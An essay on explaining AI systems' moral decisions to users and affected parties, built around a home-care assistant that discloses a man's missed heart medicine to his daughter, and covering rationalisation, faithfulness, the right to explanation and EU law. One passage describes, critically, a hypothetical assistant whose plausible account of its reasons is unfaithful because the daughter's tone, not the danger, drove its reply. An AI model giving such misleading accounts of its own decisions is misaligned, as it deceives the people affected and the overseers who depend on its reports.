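# Explaining the moral decisions of AI systems to users and the people they affect

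## What does it mean to explain a machine's moral decision?

Explaining an AI system's moral decision means telling someone why the system settled a conflict between moral considerations the way it did. The topic draws on the philosophy of reasons, which studies what counts in favour of an act and what an agent acted on. It also draws on explainable AI, the branch of computer science that develops ways to find out why a model produced a given output. The question is now a practical one because people already use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as moral advisers and as agents that make ethical decisions. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar worry in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing tests may not assess the reasoning such work needs.

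For example, a home-care assistant might run in the flat of a man with a heart condition. The program logs his medicines, reminds him to take them and answers messages. It has promised to keep his health information private. (Readers who doubt that software can make promises can suppose that the company running the assistant made the promise through it.) The man has skipped his heart medicine for three days, and his daughter writes to ask whether he is well. He is the *user*, the person who operates the system. His daughter is an *affected party* because the answer affects her interests, although she didn't install the program or agree to its terms.

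The assistant could tell her everything, refuse to answer, falsely say that all is well, alert a nurse, or suggest that she call her father. Suppose it tells her that he has missed three days of heart medicine and discloses nothing else from his records. People can reasonably disagree about whether that was the right reply and about what would count as explaining it.

### When an output is a moral decision

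The assistant's reply to the daughter is a moral decision because it settles a conflict between keeping the promise and respecting the man's privacy on one side, and protecting his life on the other. Whatever the assistant does, including staying silent, favours one side. The assistant also reminds the man to take a tablet at eight o'clock, but nobody would call that a moral decision, because it involves no such conflict.

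A program can make a morally sensitive choice without having a conscience. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) set two minimal conditions on any sensible description of such a choice. Some standard has to apply to the available actions, so that they can be called "right" or "wrong", and the description has to separate the features that matter morally, such as the missed doses, from those that don't, such as the colour of the tablets. A choice can meet both conditions no matter what makes it. Knoks and Slavkovik also discuss a deliberately undemanding definition from the philosophers Floridi and Sanders, on which a moral agent is anything whose actions can cause moral good or evil. They concede that this may include quite simple animals, and they treat the definition as a stipulation, on the grounds that even a rudimentary system can harm people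 and so its actions are worth assessing.

*Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents* (Vijayaraghavan and Badea, 2023) uses a common classification of moral agents into three grades. Implicit agents cannot tell good behaviour from bad, but their designers built them to behave acceptably. Explicit agents apply ethical rules that someone has written into them. Full agents, like human beings, have desires, intentions and free will. Even an implicit agent makes moral decisions in the sense used here. For example, a filter that blocks every outgoing message containing the name of a drug decides the daughter's case against her, though nothing in the filter represents her, her father or his heart.

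Vijayaraghavan and Badea themselves use a wider definition from psychology, which covers any decision about matters such as harm and fairness, with or without a conflict. The narrower definition suits explanation better because it is limited to cases in which somebody has lost something and is likely to ask why. Under either definition, a machine's decision can be explained without first settling whether the machine is morally competent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends separating that question from the study of what language models produce in morally charged situations, since users trust, reject or act on those outputs regardless of how philosophers answer it.

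### Three explanations of one reply

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to explanations from powerful institutions. She distinguishes causal, intentional and normative explanations of what an agent does.

A *causal explanation* describes what produced the action. It may include the agent's reasons, but need not. In Vredenburgh's example, Aruna fails to collect her friend from the airport because she is ill. Her illness caused the failure, but it was not a reason on which she acted. For the assistant, a causal explanation might be: "The log held three missed doses. A message came in from a contact tagged 'family'. Together these pushed the program's risk score past the level at which it releases a medication alert." An engineer could use this explanation, but the man would learn from it only how the message came to be sent, not whether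 it should have been.

An *intentional explanation*, or motivating-reason explanation, gives the considerations that the agent acted on and saw as favouring the act. In this case, an intentional explanation would be, "The assistant told her because he had gone three days without his heart medicine and she could reach him that evening. It judged that the danger to him mattered more than its promise."

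A *normative explanation* gives the considerations that actually count for or against the act, regardless of what anyone thought they were. For example, "Telling her was right because three days without the drug put him in serious danger, she could help, and the reply revealed only what she needed to do so. The promise counted against telling her, but these reasons outweighed it."

The intentional and normative explanations read almost the same, but the difference becomes clear when something goes wrong. Suppose the log is wrong because the man has been taking tablets from an old packet and never pressed the button. The causal explanation is still correct, because the log did show three missed doses. The intentional explanation needs only a small change, to say that the assistant acted on the supposition that he had missed them. The normative explanation fails, because the danger it cites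 never existed. Someone might still defend the assistant on the evidence it had, but that would be a new normative explanation based on different facts.

*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) uses a human example of a similar gap, taken from the philosopher Maria Alvarez. John punches Peter because Peter has betrayed him. John's knowledge of the betrayal explains the punch, but his reason for punching Peter is the betrayal itself. Similarly, the log entry helps explain the assistant's reply, but the missed medicine is what would count in favour of it.

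Philosophers dispute whether a program can have motivating reasons. *Making AI Intelligible* treats as an open problem how AI systems could give reasons when they presumably lack mental states. In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its own practical reasons. They start from the premise that people use these systems because they work so well. Unconvinced readers can take "it took the danger to count for more" as shorthand for how the system weighs its inputs, and they lose little if the shorthand is accurate. Vredenburgh stays neutral on whether intentional explanations are a kind of causal explanation.

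Causal and normative explanations are harder to combine without causing harm. In the abstract for Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Kate Vredenburgh* (2020), Vredenburgh criticises what she calls rationale explanations for combining the two. These typically link a change in the inputs to a better outcome, such as "If you had taken a tablet on Tuesday, your daughter would not have heard about this." This shows the man how to prevent the next message, but it also sounds like a defence of the decision and gives no reason why he should lose his privacy for missing tablets.

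### Justification, rationalisation and faithfulness

To justify a decision is to give a normative explanation that supports it. Legal writers distinguish explanation from justification in much the same way. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), following the legal scholar Malgieri, treats an explanation as an account of the main factors that led to a decision, and a justification as an account of why the decision is right and just. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), a justification for an automated credit-scoring decision should contain the facts of the case, the legal provisions that apply to them, and an argument connecting the two that the applicant and a supervising authority can follow. A description of how the model transformed the data does not provide these.

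A justification can be sound even if it played no part in the decision. Someone who presents it afterwards as the reason for the decision is offering a *rationalisation*. If the psychologist Jonathan Haidt is right, people do this constantly. On his account, which Vijayaraghavan and Badea summarise, people have quick emotional reactions first and then use moral reasoning to justify them.

It can be hard to see what is wrong with a rationalisation, because it may cite good reasons for the act. In an example from Knoks and Slavkovik, one person gives money to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying, and another gives the same sum because most doctors have brown eyes. Both do the right thing, but only the first has *got things right*, in the sense of responding to what matters. If the second donor later explains his gift by saying that people are dying, he cites a good reason to give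 but misdescribes why he gave.

What is wrong with a rationalisation, then, is its false claim about how the decision was made. The company that runs the assistant could honestly justify the reply by writing to the man, "We have reviewed the reply and think it was right, for the following reasons. We do not know what led the program to it." If the company replaced the last sentence with "These were the program's reasons", and they weren't, the letter would become a rationalisation, even though its moral argument would be the same.

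For the person who hears the account, the same gap lies between a faithful explanation and a plausible one. A *faithful* explanation names what drove the decision, and a plausible one sounds as though it does. Suppose the man asks why the assistant told his daughter, and it answers that three days without heart medicine is dangerous and that she could get to him that night. Engineers then replay the evening, changing one thing at a time. The assistant still tells her when they swap the heart medicine for hay-fever tablets, and again when they cut the three days to one. But when they restore the original facts and delete only the words "I'm worried sick" from her message, the assistant refuses to tell her and cites its promise.

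Its answer to the man was unfaithful because her tone of voice caused the reply, even though every clause of the answer was true and the answer may have justified the reply. The man has been misled about something he could act on, since he will conclude that his hay-fever tablets are still a private matter, and they are not. Vredenburgh argues that false explanations are useless or harmful to people who plan by them, and she warns of the "pseudo-explanation" that leaves its hearer with an illusion of understanding. The faithful account ("the phrase 'worried sick' tipped it") would have satisfied nobody, but he and the company would have learned from it that something needed fixing.

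The invented replay illustrates a real worry. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that morally irrelevant factors can shift language models' judgements in indefensible ways, though the paper itself defends the models. When asked to write marking schemes for the analysis of moral cases, leading models covered 83–89% of the considerations in human-written schemes and added many more. This is evidence that they are skilled at spotting what matters. But because models can now easily produce a fluent list of the right considerations, the list alone tells a listener very little about what influenced the system's decision. Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, writing in *Nature*, use the term "facsimile problem" for a related difficulty, which is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it.

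Causal and intentional explanations can be faithful or unfaithful because they describe how the decision came about. A purely normative explanation, like the company's first letter, can only be correct or incorrect.

### What makes an act right, and telling someone about it

"Explanation" is ambiguous in another way, which affects how much an assistant ought to tell people. Väyrynen's *Varieties of Normative Explanation* separates what makes an act right or wrong from the act of explaining this to somebody. If Kant is correct, wrong actions are wrong because they treat a person as a mere means, and that would be true even if nobody had ever thought of it. Explaining follows the norms of conversation, so how much a speaker needs to say depends on what the listener already knows and cares about. If they share enough moral views, the speaker can say "Jim did wrong because he was lying" without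 adding that this was a situation in which lying is wrong, or explaining what is wrong with lying.

The father and the daughter therefore need different explanations from the assistant, even though the same facts made its reply right (if it was right). He needs to hear why the promise was overridden and exactly what she now knows. She can see the danger for herself, but she may want to know why nobody told her on the first day.

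Her question also illustrates an idea that Väyrynen discusses in a passage on the philosopher Kenneth Walden's work, that moral explanations are contrastive. They explain why one thing is so *rather than* some particular other thing. Someone might ask why the assistant told the daughter rather than a nurse, why it told her on the third day rather than the first, or why it told anyone rather than press the man once more to take his tablets. An excellent answer to one of these questions may not answer another. "She could reach him that evening" helps explain why the assistant chose the daughter over a nurse, but not why it waited until the third day. A system that always answers whichever question is easiest can be accurate every time and never tell the man what he asked.

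Explaining a decision can also do harm, so choosing how much to explain to the daughter is itself a moral decision. If the assistant explained thoroughly why it told her only about the missed doses, it might mention what else is on file and so reveal what it had held back. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) observes that full disclosure to outsiders is not always appropriate, and access can vary where personal information is at stake.

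The listener's needs affect what a speaker may leave out, but they cannot turn something into a reason. Väyrynen (2021) proposes in *Normative Explanation and Justification* that a complete normative explanation must identify features that go at least some way towards justifying a response, such as resenting the act or refraining from it. Many accounts of normative explanation do without this condition, but it rules out a familiar kind of bad answer. "The message complied with section four of our privacy policy" might reassure the man completely, but it does not explain why telling his daughter was right unless section four protects something that matters. Knoks and Slavkovik make much the same point about systems that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, whose only available defence is the uninformative "it maximized the reward".

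### Reading the system, or explaining it afterwards

Where a faithful explanation could come from depends on how the assistant works. Suppose it follows a short list of rules, including this one: if the drug is on the critical list, he has not taken it for 72 hours, and the person asking is a relative on file, disclose the missed doses and nothing else. Anyone reading the list could point to the rule that produced the reply. Vijayaraghavan and Badea call such systems transparent. They contrast these systems with black boxes, whose reasoning nobody can inspect directly and which people have to explain *post hoc*, by applying a second model after the event.

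A large neural network is a black box in this sense. One standard technique is to build a simpler stand-in, such as a small decision tree, and check whether it gives the same outputs as the network on new cases. Vredenburgh uses a distinction from the philosopher Kathleen Creel to explain that the stand-in provides only functional transparency, which is knowledge of the high-level rules that link inputs to outputs. It does not provide structural transparency, which is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules, or run transparency, which is knowledge of how one particular output came about.

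That matters a lot to the man, because he is asking about one evening. If the tree agrees with the network on 97 out of 100 new cases, it summarises the network's general behaviour well, but his case may be one of the other three. Even when the tree and the network give the same answer, they may have reached it in different ways. Two widely used tools, LIME and SHAP, address individual cases more directly. LIME approximates the model's behaviour near one input, and SHAP assigns each input feature a share of the output. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* accepts that these tools help people understand a model, but argues that a feature's contribution does not automatically amount to a legal or ethical justification. If SHAP attributes most of the reply to "days missed", the man still doesn't know why days missed should count against his privacy.

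Readable rules don't settle that either. The 72-hour rule is clear, but he can still ask why it is 72 hours and why a relative comes before a nurse. Vredenburgh suggests that the people responsible should state the rule and explain why it is appropriate. But those reasons belong to whoever wrote the rule. To describe such a system faithfully, one would say that the program applied a rule and give the designers' reasons for adopting it, without claiming that the program weighed his privacy that evening.

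Language models add a complication because they can generate explanations of their own decisions on request. Such an explanation is another output of the same black box, so it doesn't reveal how the model reached its decision. Like any other explanation produced after the decision, it needs checking against the model's internal workings.

### What a complete moral explanation would contain

Researchers who grade the moral reasoning of language models have had to decide what to look for, and an explanation should supply the same things. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* lists four abilities: finding the morally relevant facts, turning them into considerations, weighing those that conflict, and recommending an action that fits the weighing. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, give a similar list and usefully add noticing which information is missing. Combined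 with the distinctions above, these lists suggest the following standard.

1. The explanation states what the system did and what it could have done instead, including the alternative the listener has in mind.
2. It gives the facts the system relied on and admits the gaps. (Nobody had checked whether the man's cardiologist had told him to stop the drug.)
3. It sets out the considerations on each side and keeps the losing ones in view.
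4. It shows why one side prevailed in this case, and what change in the facts would have reversed the result.
5. It acknowledges what someone still owes to the losing side. Knoks and Slavkovik use the stock example of a person who misses dinner with a friend to save a drowning child: the promise still helps explain why an apology is in order.
6. The considerations it presents as the system's reasons are the ones that drove the decision. Where nobody knows what drove it, the explanation admits as much.

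The explanation to the man might be: "I told your daughter that you have missed three days of heart medicine. I told her nothing else. I broke my promise to keep your health private, and I am sorry. I did it because going without this drug can be dangerous and she could get to you tonight. I did not know whether your doctor had stopped it. If you had missed a vitamin, or if a nurse had been on her way, I would have kept quiet." This takes under a minute to read aloud and lets him judge items 1 to 5. He can't judge item 6 from the words alone, but a replay could test claims like the one about the vitamin.

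*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* would also require the explanation to cover who approved the judgement, who supervises it, and how the man can have it corrected. He may well need this information, but it concerns what he can do about the decision. An explanation of why the decision was right can be complete without it.

How deep such an explanation must go is less clear. Knoks and Slavkovik describe a division of labour in moral theory, in which reasons, such as the danger to the man, explain why an act was right overall, and a substantive theory, perhaps about bad consequences or respect for dignity, explains why the danger is a reason. The same explanation of the act is compatible with either theory, so the assistant can usually cite just the danger and the promise. Sometimes it must say more. Väyrynen's *Explanatory Pluralism in Normative Ethics* notes that when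 lying is wrong depends on why it is wrong, and the same is true of breaking a confidence. If the promise matters only because a man who feels betrayed will stop logging his medicines, it gives no reason against a disclosure he never hears about. If it matters because his health is his own business, telling his daughter behind his back is worse than telling her openly. An explanation that mentions "the promise" without saying which of these it means leaves out what he would most want to dispute.

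## Who owes such an explanation, to whom, and why?

The man with the heart condition may well want an explanation so that he can dispute his assistant's reply, but wanting one doesn't oblige anyone to give it. People often affect others without owing them an explanation. A woman who gives her spare concert ticket to one friend, for example, doesn't owe the others her reasons. If the company behind the assistant does owe the man an explanation, it must be because of something about its position or his. Several later writers start from Vredenburgh's answer in *The Right to Explanation*.

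### An interest in speaking up for oneself

Vredenburgh takes her idea of a right from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. On his account, rights limit what individuals and institutions may do at their own discretion, to prevent results that nobody should have to accept. These limits burden whoever must respect them, so each needs a defence. Vredenburgh's defence of a right to explanation has four premises.

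1. People have a weighty and widely shared interest in *informed self-advocacy*, which is the ability to put their interests and values to those who decide about them, and to pursue those interests within the rules.
2. Opaque institutions threaten that interest when they are hierarchical and people cannot avoid them.
3. Explanations protect the interest better than the alternatives do.
4. The cost of giving them is tolerable, in the sense that nobody could reasonably reject an arrangement that required them.

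The first premise covers three abilities people want: to have a say in the rules, to plan around them, and to get mistakes and unfairness corrected. Josef K., who is arrested in Kafka's *The Trial* without ever learning the charge, can do none of these things. Vredenburgh's real-life example is from Washington, D.C., which in 2009 introduced IMPACT, a complex proprietary model for evaluating its teachers. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

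The second premise restricts the argument, because Vredenburgh is concerned with institutions that unavoidably exercise power over people or that distribute goods they need as a matter of justice. The people who run these institutions can make rules for bad reasons, and those subject to the rules often can't tell. None of this depends on computers, since a bureaucracy can be as opaque as a neural network. If a health service installs the assistant as a condition of home visits, the argument clearly applies to the man. If he bought it in a shop and could return it, his claim is weaker. His daughter is an odd case because she never signed up for anything, yet she can't avoid the assistant's rules while it answers her father's messages.

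One objection to the third premise is that people need only evidence of wrongdoing, which is easier to supply than an explanation. Vredenburgh tests this objection against the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every employer used a personality test, and all of them rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, used the score to file a discrimination complaint. The evidence was enough for Behm, but most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family. An applicant who learns that she was rejected for a job because of her credit score is unlikely to know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is probably a poor one. To contest the decision, she needs a normative explanation of why the employer considered the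 score relevant.

### Rules, reasons and free experts

Vredenburgh would require decision-makers to give two kinds of explanation. A *rule-based normative explanation* states the relevant rule and the main reasons for having it, or for applying it in this case. A *rule-based causal explanation* states the rule and general facts about what tends to bring about the outcome that the rule looks for. The company might tell the man that it informs a relative after 72 hours without a critical drug because by then the danger is serious and a relative can often help soonest. It might add that people who take this drug with breakfast miss fewer doses. This second fact is deliberately about taking the drug, because if the company told him only how the log works, he might learn to press the button without taking the tablet.

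She settles on rules because of a dilemma. An explanation simple enough for everyone to follow may leave out what a person needs in order to act on it. If it is detailed enough to act on, only experts can use it, and tailoring it to each person would cost institutions too much. She therefore proposes to require high-level rules and give people free expert help in applying them to their own cases.

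Explaining a system's general rule can help people correct its errors, as happened with an Australian welfare algorithm. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so it credited seasonal workers with earnings in fortnights when they had earned little or nothing, and it sent many of them mistaken debt notices. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct the errors without knowing how the system had handled their own file. Access to experts matters too. When Indiana piloted the automation of welfare eligibility, claimants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to ring. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk is suspicious of expert help. She argues that two popular remedies, opening up the system and telling people what change would have altered the result, leave those people in problematic relationships of dependence. A free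 expert may be better than none, but the person affected would still be relying on someone else's word.

A general rule can also fail to describe how a system makes moral decisions. In the invented replay described earlier, the words "worried sick" triggered the disclosure, and the drug and the number of missed days made no difference, so a letter stating the 72-hour rule would be false of that system. Vredenburgh accepts that some processes are too complex to summarize accurately, and she thinks what is required then depends on the stakes. Where a decision distributes important benefits, such as jobs, more abstract explanations may be enough. Where it imposes serious harms or withholds entitlements, the right to an explanation rules out an opaque procedure that gives people no opportunity to understand how to conform to its rules. Exposing someone's medical record looks like a harm, so if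 the company can't state a rule that is true of its program, her view seems to imply that the program shouldn't make this decision.

### Duties of consideration

Vredenburgh thinks an explanation matters because of what people can do with it. David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl focus instead on how the decision-maker treats the person while deciding. They argue in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* that decision-makers have *duties of consideration* towards the people they decide about. Some concern what the decision-maker believes, and others concern how it acts on those beliefs. Using an opaque system sometimes violates these duties, and that counts heavily against using one.

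In the assistant's case, a company might consider the man properly by taking care to find out how ill he is and then letting that and his wish for privacy influence the reply. It can hardly claim to have done this if it doesn't know whether its program responds to the missed medicine or to the daughter's tone of voice. In that case it has failed him, even if the disclosure was right and he never asks about it.

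The two accounts therefore differ on what a good explanation can repair. If the man's interest is in self-advocacy, a truthful letter the next morning, with a way to appeal, gives him much of what he could claim. If the company owed him consideration that evening, the letter can only tell him whether he got it. The second account also makes it clearer what the company owes the daughter. The program decided whether to answer her question, so it made a decision about her as well. The company can give her worry its proper weight even on a night when it can't tell her anything.

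The right to an explanation might also have other grounds. Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base it on trust between businesses and the people they deal with. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* starts from the worry that opaque algorithms, when used in life-changing decisions, can stop people from shaping their lives according to their own goals. *No right to an explanation*, by contrast, distinguishes several meanings of the phrase and argues that, in most cases and for most kinds of explanation, people have no such right, even to explanations of specific bureaucratic decisions about them.

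### Asking a machine for its reasons

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that explanations of automated decisions would be valuable but doubts that anyone can supply the kind people want. She uses a modest account of explanation, on which naming something that made a difference to an event at least partly explains it. A flying stone, for example, helps explain why a window broke if the window wouldn't have broken without it. But naming a difference maker often leaves the listener unsatisfied. Suppose a bank's system refuses someone a mortgage because they lack a long loan history. The refusal may be fair if a loan history is a sign of responsible borrowing, but it looks much less fair if the system uses loan history only because it correlates with wealth. To tell which is the case, the applicant has to learn why loan history counted.

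Taylor thinks this demand is mistaken, because asking for reasons treats whatever made the decision as a rational being, and an automated system lacks the features that would make this appropriate. She compares it to asking a cloud why it rained on her. A system might have reasons "by proxy" if it reflects those of the company that uses it, but companies often hide their reasons too. She also points out that the right would require institutions to be far more open than anyone ever asked bank managers to be. She recommends that people judge these systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is reason enough to object, however it reached its decisions.

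The remark about proxies gives away a good deal. Nobody trained the cloud, whereas somebody trained the mortgage system, chose what it should aim at and decided to rely on it. A company's secrecy is a policy that it could change, and Taylor allows that people could reasonably ask for its reasons if it did. A defender of the right is asking for exactly this change. Vredenburgh, for her part, wants the institution to state its rule and the case for it, and she says that accountability doesn't usually require the motivating reasons behind a particular decision. So Taylor's objection does the most damage to a narrower demand, that the assistant should report how *it* weighed the man's privacy that evening. (Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, who defend talk of a system's own practical reasons, would resist even this.)

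An audit of 10,000 flats might reveal that the assistant discloses women's missed doses more readily than men's, a pattern that no single explanation would show. But the man is asking about one evening, and the assistant may have been wrong that evening even if the audit's overall results are good. Outcomes are also hard to judge when moral considerations conflict. Suppose the daughter came round and the man took his tablet, but he has told the assistant nothing since. Whether that counts as a success depends on how much his privacy matters, and the auditors would have to give reasons for their answer. Taylor leaves open how well attention to outcomes can protect fairness and autonomy.

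*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) argues that outcomes themselves give us reasons to want explainable decisions. It advises against uses of AI that largely replace human decision-making and leave people to check the outputs, but it accepts opaque systems in other roles, even for high-risk decisions, provided that the decision can still be explained. Under this approach, the assistant would flag the missed doses and a nurse would decide whether to ring the daughter. The nurse could then explain her own decision, which removes most of Taylor's worry but requires a nurse to be available at nine in the evening.

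### When explaining makes decisions worse

Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, argue that the interest in self-advocacy doesn't establish a general right to explanation. An explanation that helps people stand up for themselves has to be reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that somebody else can check it. They argue that both requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended settings, where nobody can set the criteria for a good decision in advance and the decision-maker has to discover them. The conflict arises for people and, in a similar form, for AI systems. Requiring full explanations everywhere would therefore make decisions systematically worse, which the interest in self-advocacy can't justify by itself. They still think institutions owe such explanations in some cases, on the separate grounds of legality, fairness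 and trust.

An experienced nurse often notices that a patient is getting worse before she can say what she noticed. If her manager insisted that she justify each extra visit by criteria he could check, she would make fewer visits on instinct and some patients would suffer. Similarly, the company might train a model that uses a combination of missed doses, shorter messages and lights on at three in the morning to predict a collapse better than any rule its doctors could write. To give the man reasons he could verify, the company might have to go back to a less accurate rule.

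This is a serious objection to explaining predictions, but the decision to tell the daughter also involves a moral judgment. A model may well be able to discover how much danger the man is in. But it can't learn how much danger justifies breaking a promise by fitting past cases, because they record what people did, not whether they were right to do it. The company could therefore leave the prediction opaque and state the threshold openly: "The model puts your risk of a crisis this week at one in twenty. We tell a relative when it is above one in fifty." The man could challenge the one-in-fifty threshold without understanding the model. The company could test the predictions by checking whether about one in twenty of the patients scored at that risk had a crisis.

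The reply has limits, since the man still has to take the estimate for his own case on trust. It also works only for a system built in two parts, and a language model that reads the record and writes the answer in a single step isn't so clearly divided. Anyone who thinks that moral weights, too, have to be discovered case by case will find the reply hasty. But if the company breaks a promise to him, that already affects trust, which is one of the grounds that Cordasco and Véliz do not reject.

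### Should machines meet a higher standard than people?

The company might object that a human carer would have explained herself no better. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, by John Zerilli and colleagues, defends a similar position. It reviews evidence that much human decision-making also has transparency problems, and suggests that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers can be.

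Zerilli and colleagues would treat human and machine decisions equally by relaxing what people ask of machines, but another argument for equal treatment would have hospitals and banks explain far more of what their staff decide. A nurse who reads the man's chart to his daughter and refuses to say why has wronged him as much as a program would have. In any case, no decision is purely the machine's, since people chose the training data and the thresholds and chose to use the system. On this view, the man has a claim to an explanation whenever a decision substantially affects his ability to act on his own reasons and someone is responsible for making sure he has the information. Automated decisions raise the issue more often only because most people understand nurses better than they understand software.

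Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that a double standard of transparency is sometimes right. They identify two kinds of situation in which algorithmic decisions call for more transparency than human ones, and discuss what this means for settings such as automated transport.

The care case suggests some reasons for treating a human carer and an AI assistant differently. A carer who gossips harms her dozen clients, while a fault in the assistant recurs in every flat where the same version runs. Giving reasons also affects people's later decisions. A carer who tells a client "I only speak to your family in an emergency" gives him a standard to hold her to, and she will often try to live up to it. When a program produces the same sentence, its next decision may not be affected at all.

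The effort an explanation takes also matters. Engineers can replay the assistant's evening with one word deleted, but nobody can do that with a carer. Vredenburgh argues that explanations take less effort to obtain from algorithms than from people, so the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict, and perhaps stricter. She relies on tools that recover high-level rules, which can miss what happened in a single case. Even so, the findings on human opacity that Zerilli and colleagues report mainly count against demanding *perfect* transparency. If a replay takes an engineer an hour, the company shouldn't skip it just because people can't be replayed.

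### The system, its deployer and its developer

The assistant can deliver an explanation, but it can't owe one in any useful sense. It can't pay compensation or decide to change its own rules, and the man gains nothing from holding it to a duty. The remaining parties that could owe him one are the *deployer* (the care company or health service that put the program in his flat) and the *developer* (the firm that built the underlying model).

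The deployer has the relationship with the man. It made the promise through the assistant and decided when the assistant could break that promise, so it fits Vredenburgh's description of a decision-maker. But the developer may be the only one able to say what drove the output. A sensible division is that the deployer owes the man his explanation, and the developer owes the deployer the information it needs to give a true one. If the developer refuses, the deployer can't use ignorance as an excuse, because it chose to rely on a system it couldn't explain.

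Explanations can blur this responsibility. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Gabriel Lima and colleagues warn that people may come to see a system that explains its decisions afterwards as an agent that deserves blame, which obscures its developers' role. They add that people may mistakenly think an explanation gives those affected by a decision, such as patients, control over the algorithm, and so blame them too. A company could exploit either mistake.

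The model explanation in the previous section is open to the first of these. "I broke my promise to keep your health private, and I am sorry" is clear and polite, but it presents the program as the culprit. "If you had taken a tablet on Tuesday, your daughter would not have heard about this" is open to the second, because it makes the disclosure sound like the man's own doing. A better version would be less chatty but would tell the man whom to contact: "We set the rule under which the assistant told your daughter. It meant breaking a promise we had made to you, and we are sorry. Dr Shah is responsible for the rule, and you can ask her to review it."

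### Explaining a silence

The man already knows what is in his own record, so the company can explain a disclosure to him in full. Explaining a decision to his daughter is harder, especially when the assistant has decided not to tell her something. Suppose her father has missed two days of his medicine instead of three. She asks whether he is well, the assistant declines to answer, and she asks why.

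The complete explanation would be that he has missed two days of tablets, wants this kept private, and isn't yet in enough danger to override his wish. Giving it would reveal the secret, and saying "He asked me not to tell you" would reveal that he has one. Even "I can't discuss that" would give this away if, on good days, the assistant tells her he is fine, because she will soon work out what a refusal means.

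A refusal protects the father only if his daughter would get the same answer when the news is good. The assistant might always answer, "I don't discuss his health with family. If I thought his life was in danger, I would get help." But this also withholds good news that he might have been happy to share. The answer also lets her infer that the assistant has detected no emergency. He may not mind that, but the company ought to ask him. If the log is wrong, the inference will falsely reassure her.

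The company can therefore safely explain the rule and the reasons for it to the daughter, and can do so before she sends a message. That is close to what Vredenburgh's right requires, and it is useful because once she knows that a refusal doesn't mean her father is taking his tablets, she can ring him and ask. Her father, though, needs the particulars of his own case, including who asked, what the assistant said and why.

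Someone should still be able to check why the company kept silent in this case. A nurse or an ombudsman with a duty of confidentiality could read the record and tell the daughter only that the company followed its rule. What she may be told can also change over time. If her father collapses on the fourth day and the hospital calls her, she already knows much of what the company kept from her on the second day, so it can no longer use his privacy as a reason to tell her nothing about its decision.

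### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers automated decisions that use personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but they can then still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people see the data that an organisation holds about them and, for automated decisions of this kind, obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". A recital, which guides interpretation but is not binding, mentions a right to an explanation of the decision itself. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the binding articles contain such a right.

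The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this issue on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she could require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, because she couldn't understand it, and neither would an account of every step. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. If a company objects that the explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which balances the interests. The daughter's nurse or ombudsman would play a similar role.

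The EU's AI Act goes further in one respect. Dirutigliano and Baldini contrast the GDPR's "meaningful information" with the Act's explicit right to an explanation of high-risk AI decisions. Under Article 86, a person significantly and adversely affected by such a decision can obtain from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. As adopted, the Act applied this right from 2 August 2026, but an amending law has since moved the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). It is debatable when people can first rely on Article 86. The article is separate from those duties, in a section on remedies, but it applies only to systems that the Act lists as high-risk.

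People in the United States have no general right to an explanation, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Lenders there must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, and a Colorado law due to take effect in January 2027 will require explanations of consequential decisions.

These rules apply only partly to the care example. The GDPR gives the man a right to see the record because it is about him, but it gives his daughter no such right. A medication assistant in a private flat probably isn't on the AI Act's list, so Article 86 may help neither of them. *An Uninterpretable Right* argues that rights of this sort reassure people while misleading them, because legal reasoning and machine reasoning don't match. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) adds that even a perfect explanation can leave a person with no means of challenging the decision. For example, a loan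 applicant who hears that her credit history was too short still can't show that the lender got it wrong. Vredenburgh agrees that an explanation is of little use without an appeals process, but adds that people can't make much use of that process unless they can tell whether they should appeal.

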